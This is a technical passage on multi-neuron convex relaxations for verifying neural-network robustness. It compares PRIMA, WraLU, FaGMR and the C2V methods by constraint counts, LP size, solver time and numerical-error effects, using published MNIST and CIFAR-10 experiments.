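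The same argument works for any maximum overlap s. No two groups can share s + 1 neurons, so a set of n_s neurons can contain at most C(n_s, s+1) / C(k, s+1) groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With k = 3 and s = 2, the limit for 100 neurons is all 161,700 triples, because two different triples never share more than two neurons.

Smaller sets reduce the number of groups. Splitting the 100 neurons into five sets of 20 gives 190 pairs per set, enough for 63 groups of three. The whole layer then has 315 groups instead of 1,650. If the set size n_s is fixed, the number of groups grows in proportion to the width of the layer rather than with its square, as it would with a single set.

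Larger groups need more constraints each, so the total can grow even when there are fewer groups. With 3^k − 1 constraints per group of k neurons, 1,650 groups of three add 42,900 constraints and 825 groups of four add 66,000. The triangle relaxations for the same 100 neurons add only 300.

Ma and colleagues tried many settings on MNIST-FCTiny, a network with 110 neurons. For some of these settings, the table shows how many of 100 images PRIMA verified using WraLU's constraints. Each constraint total is the number of groups multiplied by 3^k − 1.

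| n_s | k | s | Groups | Joint constraints | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 6,770 | 176,000 | 58 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 12,987 | 338,000 | 58 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 149,527 | 3.9 million | 61 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 3,334 | 267,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 5,500 | 440,000 | 62 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 600,149 | 48 million | 54 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 31,415 | 7.6 million | 71 |

For groups of three, raising the overlap from 1 to 2 gave 22 times as many constraints and verified three more images. Moving to groups of four instead, with n_s still at 20, verified two more images with 50% more constraints. The setting with 48 million constraints did worse than the one with 176,000, although extra sound constraints can only tighten a relaxation. Numerical errors are a likely reason. Ma and colleagues report that such errors occur often with hundreds of thousands of constraints, and that the solver can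 then wrongly conclude that an LP has no solution.

Müller and colleagues measured diminishing returns more directly, on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images. They randomly deleted 90% of the groups that PRIMA's parameters produce, and the remaining 10% still gave 37% of the full set's improvement over the triangle relaxation. The same number of randomly chosen groups did about 10% worse than PRIMA's groups, and matching PRIMA's groups took about twice as many random ones.

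Another way to reduce the number of groups is to compute multi-neuron bounds for only a small subset of neurons. Shmuel and Katz pick this subset with a heuristic and keep single-neuron bounds for the rest.

### Checking the count against published totals

Ma and colleagues report that, on MNIST-FCTiny, WraLU produced 175,783 joint constraints over 6,770 groups with n_s = 20 and k = 3, and 439,926 over 5,500 groups with n_s = 100 and k = 4. These totals average 26 and 80 constraints per group, or 3^k − 1. PRIMA's own method produced 322,726 and 1,073,743 constraints for the same groups, or about 48 and 195 per group.

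These totals appear to cover all the test images combined. Even if all 110 neurons were unstable and in a single layer, one image could have at most 1,998 groups of three with s = 1, far fewer than the total of 6,770. PRIMA builds an LP only for images that DeepPoly cannot prove alone, and DeepPoly proved 44 of the 100. If the totals cover the other 56, each image had an average of 121 groups, with about 3,100 joint constraints from WraLU or 5,800 from PRIMA.

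The pattern is similar for the single image that Müller and colleagues analysed. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, about 360 groups with 44 constraints each add up to roughly 15,800 joint rows. The exact hulls would have needed about 56,000. Excluding the limits on the pixels, that network has at most 2,010 base rows.

### Base rows against joint rows

Ma and colleagues also report the total number of rows passed to the LP solver. Subtracting the joint constraints from this total gives the number of base rows. For MNIST-FCTiny, the result is 19,454 with both PRIMA and WraLU, for groups of three or four neurons. This is consistent with the base rows not depending on the groups.

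The next table does the same for six of the networks, all with groups of three. The FC networks are fully connected and the Conv networks are convolutional. The last two columns show how much the counts shrink when WraLU replaces PRIMA's method.

| Network | Base rows | PRIMA's joint rows | Base share of PRIMA's LP | Cut in joint rows | Cut in all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FCTiny | 19,454 | 322,726 | 6% | 46% | 43% |
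| MNIST-FCBig | 237,210 | 3,617,811 | 6% | 48% | 45% |
| CIFAR10-FCSmall | 67,426 | 277,527 | 20% | 45% | 36% |
| MNIST-ConvSmall | 457,560 | 556,314 | 45% | 39% | 21% |
| MNIST-ConvBig | 4,931,230 | 316,714 | 94% | 7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR10-ConvBig | 6,860,266 | 65,986 | 99% | 47% | 0.4% |

The fraction of rows removed from the whole LP is the fraction of joint constraints removed multiplied by their share of the LP. On MNIST-FCTiny, almost all the rows are joint constraints, so removing nearly half of them removes nearly half of the LP. On CIFAR10-ConvBig, WraLU removes the same proportion of joint constraints, but the LP shrinks only from 6.93 million rows to 6.90 million. A reader who is told that a method "halves the constraints" therefore also needs the number of base rows to judge how much the LP shrinks.

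The two largest networks have many base rows because they have many neurons, but few joint rows because few of those neurons join groups. Both networks were trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify and tends to leave most neurons stable. PRIMA also leaves a neuron out of the groups if |l·u| is below a cutoff. Since |l·u| is twice the area of the neuron's triangle, this skips neurons whose relaxation is already nearly exact.

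If the totals for MNIST-ConvBig cover the 51 images that DeepPoly could not prove, each LP had about 96,700 base rows for 48,064 neurons, or about two per neuron. The formula 2n + 2u gives this ratio when u, the number of unstable neurons, is much smaller than n. On MNIST-FCTiny, the same calculation gives 347 base rows for 110 neurons, so more than half of the neurons were unstable.

### When WraLU produces more constraints than PRIMA

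With groups of four on MNIST-ConvBig, WraLU produced 1,417,310 joint constraints and PRIMA only 922,528. At 80 constraints per group, WraLU's total corresponds to about 17,700 groups. If PRIMA used the same groups, it averaged only 52 constraints for each, compared with 195 on MNIST-FCTiny. WraLU's count per group was no higher than usual, but PRIMA's was much lower. (Numerical errors affected some of the runs on this network.)

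Redundant inequalities in the input polytope may explain the difference. DeepPoly bounds each of the 3^k − 1 directions separately, and some of the resulting inequalities follow from others. Ma and colleagues call the constraints that WraLU builds from these redundant inequalities "Type 2" redundant constraints. WraLU cannot determine which of its two tilted candidates for such an inequality is tighter, so it combines them into one constraint. Each redundant inequality therefore still adds a row.

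Suppose three neurons in the first layer of a convolutional network take input from patches of the image that share no pixels. The largest value of x1 + x2 is then the largest value of x1 plus the largest value of x2. Likewise, the maximum of any other linear combination of the three neurons is the sum of the maxima of its terms. Of the 26 octahedral inequalities, the six that bound one neuron each therefore imply the other 20, and the input polytope is a box.

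Over a box, a joint relaxation is no tighter than the three triangles, but WraLU still tilts all 26 inequalities. Each of the six single-neuron inequalities becomes the upper line of a triangle. Each of the other 20 becomes a weighted sum of two or three upper lines. For example, the inequality for x1 + x2 becomes a weighted sum of the upper lines for x1 and x2. The LP already contains those lines as base rows, so adding the 26 joint constraints does not change the bound.

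PRIMA's number of constraints depends on the shape of the polytope. Its pruning step can discard many of these sums because they are tight at fewer vertices than the lines being summed. PRIMA should therefore produce relatively few constraints when neurons are nearly independent, while WraLU's count stays fixed. A verifier could avoid more constraints by not grouping such neurons.

### How one layer affects the next

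The number of rows in a layer also depends on how tightly the verifier has bounded earlier layers. Suppose the small network feeds another neuron with input x3 = y1 + y2 − 2.5. The true maximum of y1 + y2 is 2, so x3 never exceeds −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive. But the two triangles allow y1 + y2 to reach 3, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 on x3. The verifier must then treat the neuron as unstable and use three rows for its ReLU instead of one.

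Adding the joint constraint 2·y1 + 2·y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2 in the first layer lowers the bound on x3 to −0.5, so this one extra constraint eliminates two in the second layer. It would eliminate two more for every similar neuron.

The reduction in joint constraints can be even larger. If a layer has 99 unstable neurons in one set, adding one more raises the maximum number of groups of three from 1,617 to 1,650. At 26 constraints per group, that neuron can add 858 joint constraints. Halving the unstable neurons from 100 to 50 lowers the maximum number of groups to 408, about a quarter of 1,650.

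DeepPoly would miss the improvement in this example, because it uses only single-neuron bounds and still finds that x3 can reach 0.5. To benefit, the verifier has to compute the bounds on x3 with an LP that includes the joint constraint. Müller and colleagues tested this kind of refinement on 100 MNIST images and the network with five layers of 100 neurons:

| | Triangles only | With joint constraints |
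|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly's bounds on each neuron | 21 verified | 28 verified |
| Bounds refined by LP | 27 verified | 45 verified |

Separately, the two improvements added seven and six images. Together they added 24, which suggests that tighter early layers help later ones considerably.

Refinement adds computation because joint constraints accumulate with depth, as the triangle rows do in the LPs of Rubies-Royo and colleagues. If the 360 groups in the earlier example were spread evenly, each layer would add about 3,200 joint rows. An LP for a neuron in the third layer would include 6,300 of them, and the final LP 15,800. A redundant row recurs in the LPs for all later layers, so it appears in more LPs the earlier its layer is, and only the final LP includes rows from the last layer.

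Constraints add up across layers rather than multiplying, because PRIMA computes a new octahedral input for every group. For a group of size k, this input has 3^k − 1 inequalities, regardless of how many constraints the earlier layers have. A group of three in the tenth layer therefore starts from 26 inequalities, just like a group of three in the first.

Passing every constraint on would give tighter inputs, but the number of constraints could grow very quickly. In a network with only three neurons per layer, WraLU turns 26 input constraints into 32 constraints on the inputs and outputs together (m + 2n, including the lower ones). To describe the outputs alone, the verifier would have to eliminate the three inputs. If the inequalities split evenly at each step of Fourier–Motzkin elimination, the 32 would become 256, then 16,384, then 67 million. The octahedral input replaces this list with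 26 inequalities.

### Removing stable neurons

On the largest networks in the table, most rows describe stable neurons, so removing joint constraints barely shrinks the LP. The verifier can simplify the stable neurons instead.

A verifier must prove that a neuron is stable before it can replace the neuron's relaxation with its exact equation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this replacement is sound. The tighter constraints may let the verifier prove that more neurons are stable, so it can repeat the process until it finds no more.

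Each newly stable neuron also reduces the work of an exact verifier. As *Clip-and-Verify* notes, U unstable ReLUs have at most 2^U combinations of active and inactive states, so stabilising one neuron halves this limit.

Quick methods miss some stable neurons. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises its bounding lines, to find inactive neurons and removes them before solving. Finding every inactive neuron would require running a complete verifier, which is almost as hard as solving the original problem.

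An inactive neuron outputs 0, so the verifier can delete that output from the next layer's equations and drop both of the neuron's own rows from the LP. For an active neuron, y = x, so the verifier can use one variable for both and save one row. Presolve can usually make these simplifications too, so the main algorithm probably has less work than the millions of base rows in the ConvBig LPs suggest.

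To remove an active neuron's last row, the verifier substitutes the neuron's weighted sum into every equation of the next layer. This saves a row but can add nonzeros. Suppose three consecutive fully connected layers have 200 neurons each. Removing one active neuron from the middle layer deletes a row with 201 nonzeros but adds the first layer's 200 outputs to each of the third layer's 200 equations, so the LP has a net gain of about 39,600 nonzeros. Removing each further active neuron saves 401 nonzeros, because the first layer's outputs are already in those equations. Substituting out all the active neurons therefore reduces the number of nonzeros only when more than about 100 of the 200 are active.

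*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) applies the same substitution to semidefinite programs (SDPs). SDP relaxations are usually tighter than LPs and take longer to solve, because they also represent products of pairs of variables, arranged in matrices. Each matrix covers two neighbouring layers, and its number of rows and columns is one plus the number of neurons it includes. If each layer has 30 active and 30 unstable neurons, removing the active ones shrinks the matrix from 121 × 121 to 61 × 61, which leaves about a quarter of the entries.

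In tests on a network named 9x100, inactive neurons were removed in every case. Removing active neurons as well cut the solving time of one existing SDP method by more than half, whatever the ratio of active to unstable neurons. It cut the solving time of the paper's own method, tested on ten images, by more than 60% when there were more than 1.5 active neurons for each unstable one.

The smaller SDPs were also looser. Substitution creates products of neurons in non-adjacent layers, and the matrices do not contain these products. Boyer and colleagues replace them with linear bounds, so an exact equation becomes four inequalities. As a result, their method certified fewer images on this network. This loss shrank as the share of stable neurons grew. An LP contains no products, so the same substitution leaves its bound unchanged.

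## Whether smaller linear programs were solved faster in published tests

The main published evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who ran PRIMA twice on each network, once with its own joint constraints and once with WraLU's. WraLU's LPs had fewer rows in 31 of 32 comparisons, but Gurobi solved them faster in only 22. Other things changed along with the number of rows, so LP size had little to do with some of the speedups and some of the cases without one.

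### The WraLU experiment

Both versions grouped neurons by the same rules, used bounds from DeepPoly and ran on the same machine with a 64-core processor. The test covered 22 networks with 110 to 62,464 neurons. Ten were standard benchmarks from ERAN, the open-source verifier that includes PRIMA. Ma and colleagues added twelve more, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing, shortened to FMNIST below) and EMNIST (handwritten letters).

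The tests used the first 100 images that each network classified correctly. The verifier built LPs only for the images that DeepPoly could not prove robust. The ten benchmark networks ran with groups of three neurons and again with groups of four. The other twelve ran only with groups of three, because numerical errors were too frequent on large networks. The table shows eight of the 32 comparisons, with rows and solving times summed over all the images.

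| Network | Group size | LP rows, PRIMA | LP rows, WraLU | LP time, PRIMA | LP time, WraLU | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FCTiny | 3 | 342,180 | 195,237 | 19.9 s | 10.2 s | −49% |
| EMNIST-FCWide1 | 3 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 1,061 s | 594 s | −44% |
| MNIST-FCBig | 4 | 40.5 million | 15.6 million | 3,786 s | 3,181 s | −16% |
| MNIST-ConvBig | 3 | 5.25 million | 5.23 million | 264 s | 167 s | −37% |
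| MNIST-ConvBig | 4 | 5.9 million | 6.3 million | 239 s | 237 s | −1% |
| MNIST-FCWide1 | 3 | 5.2 million | 2.9 million | 1,278 s | 1,609 s | +26% |
| CIFAR10-ConvSmall | 3 | 1.5 million | 1.3 million | 180 s | 302 s | +68% |
| CIFAR10-ConvSmall | 4 | 6.5 million | 6.0 million | 509 s | 868 s | +70% |

On MNIST-FCTiny and EMNIST-FCWide1, time fell by about the same proportion as the number of rows, as the claim predicts. On MNIST-FCBig, WraLU used 62% fewer rows than PRIMA but took only 16% less time. Presolve may already have been discarding many of PRIMA's extra rows.

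The results varied with the type of network and the share of rows removed. WraLU's LPs were solved faster in 17 of the 20 comparisons on fully connected networks, but in only 5 of the 12 on convolutional ones. LP time fell by an average of 17% in the 16 comparisons where WraLU removed at least 40% of the rows, and the average change in the other 16 was zero.

Ma and colleagues' table shows that WraLU reduced LP solving time by an average of 2% on the twelve added networks, although their summary gives the average as around 10–20%. WraLU was faster on seven of these networks and slower on five, and the total LP time over all twelve rose from 41,344 to 42,102 seconds. On the ten benchmark networks, the average reduction was 12%. The claim in the paper's introduction that solving time falls by up to half fairly describes the best cases.

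### Separating the number of rows from the kind of rows

WraLU uses fewer constraints than PRIMA, and the constraints themselves are different. WraLUX processes the neurons in two orders and keeps both sets of constraints, so its results help to separate the effect of having fewer constraints from the effect of having different ones.

With groups of three, WraLUX's LPs were within 10% of the size of PRIMA's on 20 of the 22 networks. WraLUX was faster on ten of these networks and slower on the other ten, with differences ranging from 44% less time to 58% more. Because solving times can differ this much between LPs of similar size, a modest difference in time between PRIMA and WraLU on a single network is weak evidence about the effect of row count.

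Comparing WraLU with WraLUX gives better evidence for the claim than the comparison with PRIMA that the paper emphasises, because WraLUX's LP contains all of WraLU's constraints plus those from the second order. The smaller LP was faster in 25 of the 32 comparisons, including all 20 on fully connected networks. On those 20, WraLU had 44% fewer constraints on average and took 25% less time.

All seven exceptions were on the largest convolutional networks, ConvBig and ConvBig2. Ma and colleagues report numerical errors for at least one method in four of the seven.

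### The number of LPs solved

The number of LPs a verifier solves varies by image. To prove that an image is robust, it has to rule out every rival class (nine in MNIST), but it can stop as soon as it fails to rule one out. Ma and colleagues note that proving more images robust therefore means solving more LPs, so a tighter relaxation can increase the total LP time even if each LP is faster.

This could explain the result on MNIST-FCWide1. DeepPoly left 50 images unproved, of which PRIMA proved 17 and WraLU 24. If every proved image took nine LPs and every failed image took one, PRIMA would have solved 17 × 9 + 33 = 186 LPs and WraLU 24 × 9 + 26 = 242, or 30% more. WraLU's LP time was 26% higher than PRIMA's, so its time per LP would have been slightly lower.

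The same assumption roughly accounts for the difference in time on the network's FMNIST counterpart, where WraLU proved 17 of the 54 remaining images and PRIMA proved 10. WraLU would have solved 42% more LPs than PRIMA, and it took 47% longer. The assumption is extreme, since DeepPoly may already have ruled out some classes and a failed image may need several LPs before the failure. But even under this assumption, which favours the smaller LPs, removing 44% of the rows made almost no difference to the time per LP.

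On CIFAR10-ConvSmall, both methods proved eight more images with groups of three and ten more with groups of four, so they probably solved a similar number of LPs. The smaller LPs still took about 70% longer, which needs another explanation.

The most likely cause is that the solver needed more iterations. PRIMA's method produced only about 34 constraints per group on this network, compared with 48 on MNIST-FCTiny, which suggests that many of the grouped neurons were nearly independent. If so, many of WraLU's constraints would be weighted sums of triangle rows. When two triangle rows are tight at a corner, their sum is tight there too, and such ties can make the simplex method perform pivots that make no progress. This explanation is a guess, because the published tables don't include iteration counts.

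### When the solver wrongly finds no solution

A sound relaxation always has at least one feasible point, because the neuron values from running the network on the original image satisfy every constraint. Even so, Gurobi sometimes reported that one of Ma and colleagues' larger LPs was infeasible.

This error is dangerous in a verifier. If the LP describes all the ways the network could misclassify an image, "no solution" means that the image is safe. When a rounding error produces that result, a program without safeguards would count it as a proof. Ma and colleagues count the affected images as unverified.

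Rounding can make a computed constraint slightly too tight, and such errors have many chances to conflict in a large LP. Solvers also accept small constraint violations, and Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. When an LP is barely feasible or barely infeasible, the answer can depend on the steps the solver takes.

For example, suppose y and z must not be negative, and y + 1000z = −0.0005. This has no exact solution. If the solver sets z to 0, then y is −0.0005, which is far outside the tolerance, so it reports that the problem is infeasible. If it sets y to 0, then z is −0.0000005, which is within the tolerance, so it reports a solution. Gurobi's *Models at the edge of infeasibility* describes the same effect and notes that presolve can also change the answer. According to a reply in the forum thread *Hidden feasibilityTol during solve, more strict than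 default?*, changing the random seed can be enough to change it.

Ma and colleagues recalculated in exact fractions, left neurons with very small triangles out of the groups, and ran Gurobi with a stricter NumericFocus setting, which makes the solver guard more against rounding errors.

The NumericFocus setting affects the times being compared. According to Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues*, it can switch to higher-precision arithmetic and a stricter rule for factorising matrices, which can make solving much slower. An LP with more numerical trouble may therefore take longer for reasons other than its size.

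Numerical errors can also make an LP look fast to solve, because a solver may stop early when it wrongly concludes that no solution exists. On EMNIST-ConvBig2, WraLUX had the largest LPs of the three methods and the shortest LP time, 4,838 seconds, compared with 7,011 for PRIMA and 9,219 for WraLU. But it verified none of the 48 images that DeepPoly had left unverified, while PRIMA verified 13 and WraLU 17. Ma and colleagues mark WraLUX's result as affected by numerical errors.

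The same problem undermines the result on MNIST-ConvBig with groups of three, where LP time fell by more than a third although the number of rows fell by only 0.4%. Numerical errors also affected the runs on this network. With groups of four, WraLU proved one additional image and PRIMA proved seven, although their LP times were almost equal. These comparisons count among WraLU's 22 successes, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of fewer constraints.

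Gurobi's documentation suggests diagnosing a doubtful answer by tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and solving again, or by looking for a small set of constraints that conflict. A verifier can also check more directly by running the network on the original image and substituting the values of all the neurons into the LP. Any row that fails by more than rounding error is wrong, and if every row holds, the solver's answer is wrong.

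Rounding can also affect an LP even when the solver reports no error. According to the documentation for *ERAN*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, the tool's methods remain sound under floating-point rounding, except for the LP and MILP solver.

### LP time and total time

WraLU reduced the total verification time in 27 of the 32 comparisons and the LP time in 22. The total also includes the time spent running DeepPoly's analysis, calculating the joint constraints and building each LP. On MNIST-FCTiny with groups of three, the total fell from 112 to 70 seconds. Solving the LPs faster saved about 10 of these 42 seconds, and calculating the joint constraints faster saved 19.

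On some networks, the reduction in total time did not come from faster LP solving. With WraLU, the total for CIFAR10-ConvBig2 fell by about seven hours, from 107,499 to 81,729 seconds, even though LP solving took 930 seconds longer. Calculating the constraints took only 85 seconds less, and the rest of the work took 26,600 seconds less.

Part of that may be the time needed to write rows into the LP, which depends on the number of constraints. But this can't explain the difference on CIFAR10-ConvBig with groups of three, where the two LPs differed in size by only 0.4%. Apart from LP solving and calculating the joint constraints, the work took 9,074 seconds with PRIMA and 7,901 with WraLU, a difference of 13%. The two versions should have done almost exactly the same work here, so the difference most likely came from variation in run times on this machine, perhaps because of other programs.

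Ma and colleagues report only one LP time for each setting, without saying how much it varies between runs. Two of WraLU's 22 successes and two of its ten failures involve time differences of less than 3%. If the time for identical work can vary by 13%, a repeat run could easily reverse these four results.

Time limits also complicate the comparison. SRI Lab warns that ERAN's results vary with processor speed because the program limits how long Gurobi can run on a problem. If the solver reaches the limit, the verifier records a shorter time than the LP needed and may fail to verify the image. A faster LP can therefore increase the number of images verified instead of reducing the recorded time.

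The share of time spent in the solver also depends on the network. Müller and colleagues found that calculating joint constraints took about half of PRIMA's run time on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, but only 7% on a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. They identify the CPU-based LP solver as the main bottleneck for large networks. Newer verifiers avoid this solver for some tasks. *Clip-and-Verify* reports a specialised GPU method that computes one kind of bound about 880 times faster than Gurobi.

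### Tests that change less at once

Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with a version that computed exact hulls for the same kind of groups. PRIMA's approximation used 44 constraints per group instead of 156. Both versions verified 28 of 100 images. The final LP was solved eight times faster with PRIMA's constraints, a larger factor than the reduction in the number of constraints.

The difference was also large when the verifier used LPs to refine the bounds on individual neurons. With exact hulls, it verified 52 images and took an average of 313 seconds per image. With PRIMA's constraints, it verified 55 and took 100 seconds. Exact hulls are at least as tight as PRIMA's approximations, so with unlimited time the verifier should verify at least as many images using them. Müller and colleagues attribute the extra verified images to the time limits, since the smaller LPs finished more often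 and gave tighter bounds.

*Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* presents a test that varies the number of groups. Its tool, FaGMR, is a version of PRIMA that estimates the volume of each group's relaxation before computing it and drops the groups whose relaxations look loosest. The method for generating constraints and the solver stay the same.

On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, FaGMR reduced the average number of groups by 39%, from about 2,300 to 1,400. LP time fell by 37%, from 5,100 to 3,200 seconds, and both tools verified 452 of the 471 images. The time fell almost in proportion to the number of groups, as expected if joint constraints made up most of the LP.

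On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, FaGMR reduced the number of groups per image by 32%, from 37 to 26, but LP time fell by only 8%. With so few groups, the LP probably contained about as many base rows as joint constraints, so removing a third of the groups shrank the LP by much less than a third. Again, the number of images proved stayed the same.

FaGMR's LP time fell in all four published settings, a more consistent result than Ma and colleagues' comparison of PRIMA with WraLU. But total time depends on more than the number of groups. On a large MNIST network, FaGMR halved the number of groups but took 97 seconds per image instead of 90. Estimating the volumes takes time, and PRIMA also ran out of memory on two images that FaGMR completed.

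### What a controlled test would look like

None of these experiments completely isolates the effect of row count. A better experiment would save the LPs from a verifier, delete only redundant rows from a copy of each, and time the solver on both versions. Both would have the same feasible region and optimum, so any difference in time would come from the solver.

Such a test would hold several other things fixed:

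- the images, neuron bounds, groups and objectives
- the number of LPs solved, with no early stopping when an image fails
- the solver version, algorithm, precision settings and number of processor cores
- the time limit, set high enough that no LP reaches it

A test should run each pair of LPs several times with different random seeds, since the solver's path through a degenerate LP can change by chance. It should also record the number of iterations and the rows and nonzeros left after presolve. These figures would show whether a speed-up came from faster iterations or fewer of them, and whether presolve would have deleted the rows anyway. The two optimal values should agree to within the tolerance, so comparing them would catch numerical errors.

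WraLU's output contains exact copies of rows that the LP already has, like those in the diamond example, and weighted sums of such rows. Deleting these copies and sums would be a convenient first test of the claim, in the case most favourable to it.

A separate experiment should delete useful rows and measure how much the bound weakens and how many proofs the verifier can no longer complete. Combining the two experiments would make the result hard to interpret, because a verifier could become faster by stopping sooner on difficult images without proving them.

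### What more constraints bought

Müller and colleagues tested different numbers of groups on the network with five layers of 100 neurons, using 100 MNIST images. With triangle relaxations alone, they verified 21 images in an average of 2.6 seconds. Adding groups of three within sets of 20 neurons, with an overlap of one, raised the number verified to 28 and the average time to 6.5 seconds.

Adding further constraints did not help the verifier prove more than 28 images. Allowing groups to share two neurons raised the average time to 67.8 seconds, groups of four took 54.1 seconds, and forming groups of three within sets of 100 neurons took 16.6 seconds. Using LPs to refine the neuron bounds was a much better use of time, raising the number of proofs to 45 at an average of 99 seconds.

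Ma and colleagues tested larger numbers of constraints on MNIST-FCTiny, where numerical errors eventually outweighed the benefit of adding more. The table shows the results with WraLU's constraints, including the total times for 100 images.

| Set size | Group size | Maximum overlap | Images proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 58 | 70 s |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 62 | 145 s |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 64 | 460 s |
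| 100 | 3 | 2 | 65 | 2,059 s |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 71 | 7,067 s |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 54 | 7,568 s |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 49 | 115,975 s |

The best setting proved 13 more images than the fastest one but took 100 times as long. The last setting, with about 120 million joint constraints over all the images, took 32 hours and proved only five more images than triangle relaxations alone, which took 21 seconds. The decline in proved images was probably due to false infeasibility or to LPs that the solver never finished.

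Memory can also run out. The FaGMR experiments included a version of PRIMA that used every possible group of three. On a nine-layer MNIST network, this raised the average number of groups from 338 to about 1,500, and the number of proofs fell from 911 to 891. That drop equals the number of images on which the program ran out of memory. This version could mostly complete eight settings, and it produced more proofs than PRIMA's default selection in only one of them, by 959 to 958.

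## Adding constraints only when needed, and bounding without an LP solver

PRIMA and WraLU add all their constraints to the LP before the solver starts, so the solver processes every constraint, including those with no effect on the bound. A verifier can instead add a constraint only when a solution violates it, or compute joint constraints for only a few neurons. It can also skip the LP solver and calculate a bound directly from the constraints.

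### A single neuron with exponentially many constraints

The triangle relaxation treats a neuron's input as a single number and ignores the values that add up to it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together. For a neuron that computes y = max(0, w1·z1 + … + wn·zn + b), where each zi can take any value in its own range, the paper describes the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and output. Anderson and several of the same colleagues had earlier described this set using an extra variable for each neuron, but the 2020 version needs only inequalities.

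Two of them are familiar: y is at least 0 and at least the weighted sum. The others limit y from above. Let pi be the end of zi's range that makes wi·zi smallest, and qi the other end. Start with every input at qi, where the weighted sum is largest. Then move a set I of inputs to their low ends, pi, so that the sum falls to some value R that is still not negative. Finally, choose one more input, h, whose move would make the sum negative. Each such choice of I and h gives one inequality:

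y ≤ Σ wi·(zi − pi) + R·(zh − ph)/(qh − ph), where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

For example, the neuron y = max(0, z1 + z2 + z3 − 1.5), with each input between 0 and 1, has a weighted sum of at most 1.5. Lowering one input from 1 to 0 reduces that maximum to 0.5, and lowering a second reduces it to −0.5. So I contains one input, h is either of the other two, and there are six inequalities. One of them is y ≤ z3 + 0.5·z2. Its right side is never negative, so it holds when the neuron is inactive. When the neuron is active, y = z1 + z2 + z3 − 1.5. This is at most z3 + z2 − 0.5 because z1 ≤ 1, which in turn is at most z3 + 0.5·z2 because z2 ≤ 1. The average of the six inequalities is y ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2 + z3), the upper line of the triangle relaxation.

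A neuron with three inputs can have at most six of these constraints. For n inputs with nonzero weights, the maximum is ⌈n/2⌉·C(n, ⌈n/2⌉), which is about 1.8 million for 20 inputs and 9 × 10^60 for 200. No solver could store the full list for one neuron in an ordinary fully connected layer.

### Finding the most violated constraint

The verifier does not need the full list of inequalities. It solves the LP with only the triangle constraints, then finds the missing inequality that the solution violates most. This search is called the separation problem, and it is easy to solve here.

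Suppose the LP returns z1 = 1, z2 = 0.6, z3 = 0.2 and y = 0.9, although the real neuron would output 0.3. To find the tightest inequality at this point, the verifier assigns each input an amount, so that the amounts add up to the largest possible weighted sum, 1.5. Each amount can be at most wi·(qi − pi), which is 1 here, and is multiplied by the fraction of the input's range that lies between pi and its current value. These fractions are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The sum of the products is smallest when z3 gets 1 and z2 gets 0.5, which gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. This corresponds to the inequality y ≤ z3 + 0.5·z2. Since y is 0.9, the point violates it, and the verifier adds that one row and solves again. If y had been 0.5 or less, the point would have satisfied all six inequalities.

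Sorting the n inputs takes about n log n steps, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved in time proportional to n. They use this to show that a suitable algorithm can solve the LP with all the inequalities in polynomial time, even though writing them down would take exponential time. The total number of constraints need not determine the solving time, because an optimal corner depends only on the constraints that are tight there.

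The method closes the gap in the small network from the first section, where triangles gave an upper bound of 3 on y1 + y2 and the true maximum was 2. At the LP solution z1 = 1, z2 = 0, y1 = y2 = 1.5, separation finds y1 ≤ z2 + 1 for the first neuron and y2 ≤ 1 − z2 for the second. The solution violates both, and adding them together gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2. Each inequality involves only one ReLU, so here the verifier gets the exact bound without any joint constraint. (A simplex solver would return a corner such as z1 = z2 = 1 instead. Only the second inequality fails there, so the verifier would need another round to find the first.)

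For a neuron with 200 inputs, one of these rows can have 201 nonzeros, as many as 33 joint constraints on three neurons have in total.

### What on-demand constraints achieved

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers. One of them, OptC2V, starts from the triangle LP. In each of three rounds, it adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron, so each LP gains at most three rows per neuron. Gurobi's dual simplex solver restarts from its previous basis after each round, which makes later solves faster.

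FastC2V uses no LP solver. Like DeepPoly, it keeps one upper and one lower line per neuron and substitutes backwards to compute a bound. It then reconstructs the solution that attains this bound, replaces the upper line of any neuron for which the separation step finds a violated inequality, and substitutes backwards again. The number of constraints stays the same.

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified on five of the seven networks, and the average time per image. The triangle LP here also uses LP to compute the bounds on every neuron. The kPoly figures come from Singh and colleagues' own experiments, so the kPoly times are not comparable with the others.

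| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 441 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 506 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 347 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 736 |
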